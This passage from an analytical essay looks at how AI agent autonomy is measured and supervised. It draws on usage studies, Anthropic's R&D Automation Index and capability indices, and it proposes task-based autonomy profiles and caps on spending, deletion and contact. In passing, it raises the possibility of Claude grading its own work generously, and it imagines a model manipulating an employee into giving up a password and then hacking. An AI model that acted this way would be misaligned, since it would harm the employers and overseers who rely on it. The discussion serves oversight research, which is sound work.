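| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its highest | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Claude's requests for clarification | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of turns, less frequent than interruptions |

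Both studies found that most turns are very short and a few are very long, but they differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. The difference matters because Anthropic presents Claude's questions as an important form of oversight. It may be partly due to how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues seem to count uses of a built-in tool for asking questions, which would miss a question that Claude writes at the end of its reply.

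Users in the Stanford data also objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. A language model labelled these objections, with some errors, but they were far more common than interruptions. An agent that runs for half an hour without interruption may still have done something its user didn't want.

Outside programming, people seem to keep agents under tighter control. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in use or in pilot trials, in fields such as finance and healthcare. Among the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 per cent reported ten or fewer and 47 per cent reported fewer than five.

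In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team used a sealed environment and strict checks on the results.

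Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through professional networks and events connected with Berkeley, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Their data also end in November 2025. But the interviews, unlike usage records, show why teams held their agents back. The teams did so deliberately because they couldn't otherwise make the agents reliable enough.

OpenAI's records show that people can use the same technology very differently. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7 per cent never did, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on what a model can do, it would look similar wherever the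 same model was available. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and how work is reviewed.

Outside users were also asking for bigger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. The model based its estimates on the text of the requests, so the figures measure what people tried to delegate, whether or not Codex finished the work. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product.

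In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. The autonomy they reported giving their agents varied much more between programmers than between activities. Autonomy may still depend on the details of the task. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to adjust their autonomy as they work, reports that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. The two findings are compatible if programmers treat debugging and testing much alike but are careful about a particular password file in both.

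Wu and colleagues also found that, among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is dangerous because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Rates of auto-approval therefore understate how much freedom agents have. A user who clicks "yes" to every request gives the agent nearly as much freedom as one who has turned the requests off, but only the second is counted as using auto-approval.

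Approving actions is only one way to keep control of an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A programmer who gives an agent a disposable copy of the code, approves everything and then reads every changed line may exercise more control than one who absent-mindedly approves each command on the live system.

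### Could models handle more freedom?

Anthropic concludes in its February study that there is "a significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers two main pieces of evidence. First, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something other than capability was limiting their length. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

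Greater capability could still be one cause of the steady growth. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread any sudden jump over a week, and users may need several weeks to discover what a new model can do. Improvements to the harness, which Anthropic says arrive daily, also make the whole system more capable without a new model. The fall after mid-January partly supports Anthropic, because Claude presumably hadn't become less able over the holidays, so turn length must depend partly on who is using it and for what. But that is also a reason not to treat the earlier rise as a sign of growing trust.

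Turn length is a weak measure of freedom, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model shortens the turn without changing how much freedom the agent has. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, a model that generated text 2.5 times as fast would finish it in 18 minutes. Several agents working in parallel would also shorten the turn. A user who asks an agent to rename a file produces a turn of a few seconds, even if she would have trusted it with the whole website. Short turns are evidence of unused ability only if people had longer jobs they wanted done and chose not to delegate them.

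The results from Anthropic's staff are also consistent with no overhang. If a model gets better at hard tasks, people have less reason to intervene, so freedom would rise with ability even if the two had always matched. To show that ability is ahead of freedom, Anthropic would need evidence that the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary, but it doesn't say how many of them saved a session from failure.

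Anthropic sets its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, beside METR's 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two can't be compared directly. Because the horizon counts human working time, the apparent gap could disappear altogether. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn does the work of

42 × 7 = 294 minutes

which is 4 hours 54 minutes of human work, almost exactly METR's figure. The true ratio will vary from task to task, and even odds of success are too low for many users.

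Evidence about what happens when people give agents more freedom is mixed. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the kept code grew from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months. Users kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56 per cent when people and agents shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more of the code because they checked it less closely. The two kinds of session also involved different people and projects, so the extra flaws may not be due to the extra freedom.

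Anthropic sells Claude, so it would benefit if customers believed they could safely let it do more. Its own model also made most of the judgments about complexity, success and human involvement. If the model overestimated success, the overhang would look larger than it is. These are reasons to treat the study with caution but not to dismiss it, because Anthropic measured turn lengths, approvals and interruptions directly, and the Stanford data broadly confirm its findings on turn lengths. Anthropic also published several of the facts that weaken its conclusion. A better test would give similar users the same tasks and the same model, require approvals from only half of them, and compare success rates and damage.

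Even if such a test found that agents did just as well without approvals, several things could explain why people had given them less freedom. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) distinguishes what AI can do, what people make available to workers, what workers use and what they hand over. Suppose an agent can update a company's accounts. The company may not have connected it to the accounting system, the bookkeeper may never have tried it, or she may use it for drafts but enter the figures herself. Better models would not directly remove any of these limits.

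Some of the limits are also reasonable, since a success rate good enough for meeting reminders may be far too low for insurance approvals. The claim that models could handle more is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and situation, as is the claim that a machine is autonomous.

When Wu and colleagues asked programmers what would persuade them to give their agents more autonomy, most wanted reliable work. In more than half of the responses, they also asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. The owner of the web shop might let her agent publish repairs if she could restore the previous version of the site with one click, even if the agent made as many mistakes as before.

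## Autonomy profiles or one overall rating

The owner of a web shop can test an agent on her own past jobs and set its permissions one by one because she knows what she wants it to do. The agent's developer doesn't know this. A thermostat's designer decides before anyone buys it that it will regulate temperature, but the user of a general-purpose agent chooses its task after release and may choose another an hour later. One customer may ask it to refund a pair of shoes and another to plan a funeral. The developer can't list these tasks in advance, let alone measure how well the agent does each of them. If a statement about autonomy is incomplete without a task, it is hard to see what the developer could truthfully tell buyers about the agent's autonomy.

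Even a list limited to existing office work would be very long. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 tasks that involve a computer in the occupational database O*NET. Running an agent fifty times on each would produce 290,300 results. At 15 minutes per result, one person would need about forty years to judge them all, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. The database also describes jobs as people do them, so it leaves out work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as comparing every invoice from the past ten years with every delivery note.

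Users don't always know what the task is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that what needs doing in real workplaces is sometimes unclear, and that goals may change as people work. A request to "sort out Mrs Patel's complaint" could end in an apology, a refund or a corrected address. Listing what agents cannot do would be no easier. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had, so such a list could soon be out of date.

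### A profile of an office agent

One response is to replace the single rating with an autonomy profile, which lists what the agent can do and is allowed to do for each task and set of conditions. The table shows a profile of an invented agent, A, at a company that sells garden furniture.

| Task | Success alone | Permission | Human check | Cost of a failure that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
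| Drafting replies | 98% | Write drafts but not send them | A clerk reads every draft | £5 |
| Web research | 94% | Read public pages | A clerk checks one report in ten | £10 |
| Issuing refunds | 70% | Refund up to £100 | A manager looks at the total on Fridays | £50 |
| Changing the customer database | 90% | Change a copy | An engineer tests each change before it goes live | £2,000 |

The company has put its supervision in the wrong place. The agent is worst at refunds, yet it issues them before anyone checks them, and the company loses an average of £15 on each (30 per cent of £50). A clerk reads every draft to prevent an average loss of 10p, which is probably less than the cost of a minute of her time. Paying the engineer to check database changes is better value, since each unchecked change would lose the company £200 on average.

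Now suppose that a rival agent, B, has the same average success rate. To compare the agents for a particular office, the manager can weight each task's success rate, sᵢ, by its share of the work, wᵢ:

weighted success = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

The table does this for a press office and a returns desk. The press office's work is 50 per cent replies, 40 per cent research and 5 per cent each for the other two tasks. The returns desk's work is 60 per cent refunds, 20 per cent replies and 10 per cent each for the other two tasks. These figures are also invented.

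| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | 98% | 88% |
| Web research | 94% | 84% |
| Issuing refunds | 70% | 96% |
| Changing the database | 90% | 84% |
| Simple average | 88% | 88% |
| Average for the press office | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| Average for the returns desk | 80% | 92% |

A is the better choice for the press office and B for the returns desk. The ranking can reverse because each agent is better than the other at one or more tasks. If A were at least as good as B at all four, no choice of weights could put B ahead. The manager doesn't need exact weights. If the work consisted only of refunds, replies and research, B would overtake A once refunds made up about 28 per cent of it.

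The agent that fails less often may still cost more. Suppose the returns desk gives each agent 100 jobs and nobody checks the results. On average, A fails 20 times and B eight times, but A's failures cost about £2,908 and B's about £3,348, because one bad database change costs as much as forty wrong refunds. If an engineer catches every bad database change, the expected costs fall to £908 for A and £148 for B, making B the better choice. The choice therefore depends on human checks and the cost of failures as well as on success rates.

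Anthropic (2026) collected similar information about Claude for its January Economic Index report, separately measuring the complexity of people's tasks, the autonomy they gave Claude and Claude's success. It then estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting the tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance in the job. This yields one number per occupation, but a reader can see which job the number describes.

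A profile still contains averages, since each row is a single rating for one kind of work. Suppose that a third of refunds are for part of an order. Agent A could then score 70 per cent by getting 95 per cent of whole-order refunds right but only 20 per cent of partial ones. The manager could add rows for partial refunds, gift cards and foreign currencies, but each would need its own tests. She could sensibly stop splitting a row when she would treat both halves the same way.

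### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build what they call *agentic profiles* out of four properties. Besides autonomy, they rate *efficacy* (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), *goal complexity* (how intricate a goal it can pursue) and *generality* (how many kinds of task it can do). They give four worked examples, each scored from 0 to 5:

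| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy, but AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. Somebody who knew only their autonomy level would have no reason to watch Claude more closely than AlphaGo. This is a good argument for keeping autonomy separate from the other three properties.

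But these profiles list properties, not tasks. They assign Claude the same level of autonomy whether it is drafting a reply or changing a database, so the furniture company would still need its own table. A regulator who has never seen the company might find the four properties more useful, because they give a rough idea of which systems need attention.

The efficacy score also fits office agents badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, *mediated* ones (where the agent affects the outside world only through people) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). An agent that changes a live database doesn't clearly fit any of these groups, because it needs nobody to carry out its decisions and handles no tangible objects.

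Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile can change when a developer adds tools, memory or better reasoning to the same model, and ask when to revise it. For a profile by task, a reasonable rule would be to retest after any change that could alter a permission. If the furniture company connects its agent to a new payment system, it should repeat the refund tests but could probably keep its existing research figures.

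Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as one property among several, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. They describe research by Shome and colleagues, who found that some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go in carrying them out. These users could learn what they wanted to know from a list of the agent's permissions, but not from a score for each property.

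### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A company can also report how its work is spread across levels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to show the public how much of AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

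| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26% |
| AL3 | More than about 64% |
| AL2 and below | Less than 10% |

Anthropic published the figure for AL4 and said that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. The last two rows follow from these figures. In February, the share at AL4 was below 1 per cent.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic compiled the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

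The index is much closer to a profile than a single rating such as "Claude is at level 4", because it allows for Claude leading some kinds of work and only helping with others. But the headline figure of 26 per cent doesn't show which work Claude leads. Leading routine testing has different consequences from leading decisions about what to train next, even if both take up the same share of the company's time.

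The levels also combine self-sufficiency with self-directedness. A task might be at AL3 because Claude needs close direction, or because the researcher chose to direct it closely without needing to. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent could come from better models, bolder researchers or both. Part of it may also come from dividing autonomy into discrete levels, because if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for them all to reach it.

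Claude did the rating, so an error in how it judges its own contribution could affect every category. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would distort the level of the ratings more than their trend, but if Claude graded more generously over time, both would be distorted.

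Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. This would help, although outsiders may still have to take the evaluators' word for the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, which is a related question. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative so that other developers would not see it.

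### Do abilities rise together?

The comparison of agents A and B assumed that an agent can be much better than its rival at one task and worse at the rest. Defenders of a single rating can reply that this is unusual, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A simple statistical model of this kind assigns each AI model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α. The predicted score is then

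score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

If this were a complete account, two agents with the same ability would have the same expected score on every benchmark, and one could calculate everything in a profile from C and the difficulty of the task.

A single number is convenient for tracking progress. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as it did before. That comparison would be much harder to make from a table of 5,806 success rates.

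OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for an even simpler number. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

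GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set. If the score uses natural logarithms, the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He thinks that this one measure largely describes a wide range of abilities, and that developers could base shared limits on it and other measurements.

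Perplexity is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone, and Pachocki himself gives most of the reasons. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements after the initial training, most notably when a model learns to reason through a problem before answering. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose over the same period from four minutes to about six hours, a ninetyfold increase.

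An index of many benchmarks would avoid that mistake, but the correlation it relies on may be less helpful than it looks. Shoe size and reading ability rise together in a primary school because both rise with age, but shoe size won't help a teacher find the best reader among the ten-year-olds. Benchmark scores likewise rise together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and these may differ mostly in which tasks they do well.

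Overall ratings have become less informative for comparing the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares them on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 the top four companies were within 25 points of each other, and competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model's answer only about 53 per cent of the time, which is little help to a company choosing an agent to issue refunds.

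Still, a common factor is useful where there is no other evidence. If one agent is far ahead of another overall, a user with an unfamiliar task would be right to try the better one first, and a profile with no row for that task wouldn't help her choose. But the common factor doesn't show the agent's success rate on the task or whether it will stay within its permissions.

### Too many tasks to test

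A second argument for one rating is that a complete autonomy profile is impossible, because nobody can test an agent on every task. Developers have to generalise from a sample, and averaging over a well-chosen sample seems an honest way to do it.

However, the sample has to be representative. Wang and colleagues found that the 43 benchmarks they examined together covered only 56.5 per cent of their classification of work by field, and no single benchmark covered more than 47.8 per cent. An average of these benchmarks gives a lot of information about programming and very little about legal work.

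Users can avoid much of the problem because they don't need the whole list. The furniture company has four tasks to test, and a hospital might have thirty. Tests of skills may also carry over from one job to another. The same benchmarks covered 85.4 per cent of Wang's classification by skill, because skills such as finding information recur in many occupations. A developer could publish results by skill, and a customer could see which skills her tasks require and test the few that matter most.

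This doesn't help when an agent is sold to millions of people, many of whom will never test it. It also doesn't show that success carries over from one task to another. An agent might reliably find opening hours on a website but miss the relevant clause in a contract, although both tasks count as finding information. For customers who can't or won't test, a general rating with a warning about uneven performance may be the best a developer can offer.

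### Thresholds and the worst ability

Rules often need a threshold, which is easier to set for a single number than for a table. A regulator may want to require an outside audit for any model above a certain level. With a profile of fifty rows, a developer could dispute each row separately.

But a threshold can apply to one row of a profile. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research and development, which covers one kind of work rather than the model's general ability. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

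A profile with separate thresholds covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include, so a general threshold may catch a danger that the profile misses. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. A regulator could use a general threshold to decide when to start looking for dangers, but not which ones to look for, so it would work best as a trigger for more detailed tests.

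For the gravest harms, the average hardly matters. Imagine two models with danger scores out of ten for hacking, biology and manipulation. One scores 9, 1 and 2, and the other scores 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, but the first could do serious damage to computer networks. A regulator worried about catastrophe would take the highest score instead:

danger = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Rating each model by its highest score gives ratings of 9 and 4. This is a sensible single rating, but finding the highest score requires scoring each ability first, so the rating summarises a profile and can't replace one. The profile also shows which abilities to restrict. The developer of the first model might withhold its hacking abilities from most customers and leave the rest unrestricted.

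The reply is weaker if the abilities work together. A model with moderate skill at manipulation might persuade an employee to give it a password, then use moderate hacking skill to do something neither ability would allow by itself. The model would then be more dangerous than its highest score in the table indicates. The reply is also weaker if developers can't separate a dangerous ability from useful ones, in which case a high score for that one ability may be enough reason to restrict the whole model.

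### A system that can do nearly everything

Profiles may be needed only temporarily. A description of a thermostat's autonomy has to name the task because there is so much a thermostat can't do, but listing tasks would be pointless for a system that could do nearly everything. Karnofsky writes that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that an AI will be able to do it soon. If he is right, success rates might eventually be close to 100 per cent in every row of a profile.

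"Nearly" is important here, because a system that could reliably do 99 per cent of the 5,806 computer tasks in O*NET would still fail at about 58 of them. A pension fund's trustees would want to know whether reconciling the fund's accounts was one of the 58. Karnofsky also argues that AI's limits have become unstable and hard to identify, not that they have disappeared. A weakness that changes with each new model is harder to allow for than one people know about.

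Competence, even if perfect, is only one column of the profile. The furniture company might have an agent that never made a mistake with refunds and still want a manager to approve large ones, because the money belongs to the company and the manager answers for it. The situation would also still matter, since even a perfectly competent agent can't reconcile accounts it hasn't seen or issue a refund without access to the payment system.

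The objection does hold for the success column. As an agent's failures become rarer and less predictable, finding them takes more tests, and the results change fewer decisions. Measuring the failure rate of an agent that fails once in 10,000 refunds might take tens of thousands of trials. At some point it would make sense to stop recording success for routine tasks and keep only the permissions, human checks and costs.

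### Rating a few consequential functions

A shorter profile could cover only the functions that matter most. In the weapons debate, diplomats concentrate on selecting and attacking targets and largely ignore navigation, because those two functions do the harm. People could rate an office agent in the same way, by its freedom to do a few consequential things, such as spending money, deleting data and contacting outsiders. This is an inference from the weapons case, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast between an AI adviser that only recommends trades and one that can carry out transactions worth millions.

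This would make the open-ended task problem much easier to handle. The developer can't know whether a user will ask for a refund or a funeral plan, but both jobs can cause direct harm in only so many ways, and the harness can control the tools involved. An illustrative rating for the furniture company's agent might look like this:

| Function | What the agent may do without approval | Limit |
|---|---|---|
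| Spending money | Return a customer's own payment | £100 each, twenty a day |
| Deleting data | Delete anything that an engineer can restore | One hundred records an hour |
| Contacting outsiders | Answer people who have written to the company | One reply per message |

The limits resemble those that states have discussed for autonomous weapons, and they cap the loss without anyone needing to know the task. However badly the agent misunderstands a request, it can't refund more than £2,000 a day. At agent A's 70 per cent success rate and £50 per mistake, the expected loss on a full day would be 20 × 0.3 × £50, or £300.

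The functions would need careful definitions, just as "select" and "identify" do for weapons. An agent that types a customer's name and illness into a search engine has arguably contacted an outsider, although it hasn't sent anybody a message. Overwriting all the addresses with blanks has the same effect as deleting them. Permission to run code would undermine all three limits unless the company sealed off the place where the code runs and tested the barriers.

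A short list also leaves out harm that people cause by acting on an agent's work. Suppose a director asks the agent to research suppliers, and it overlooks that one of them is about to go bankrupt. The agent spends nothing, deletes nothing and contacts nobody, but the director signs a contract with that supplier and the company loses its deposit. For research and other advice, she would still need to know how often the agent is wrong.
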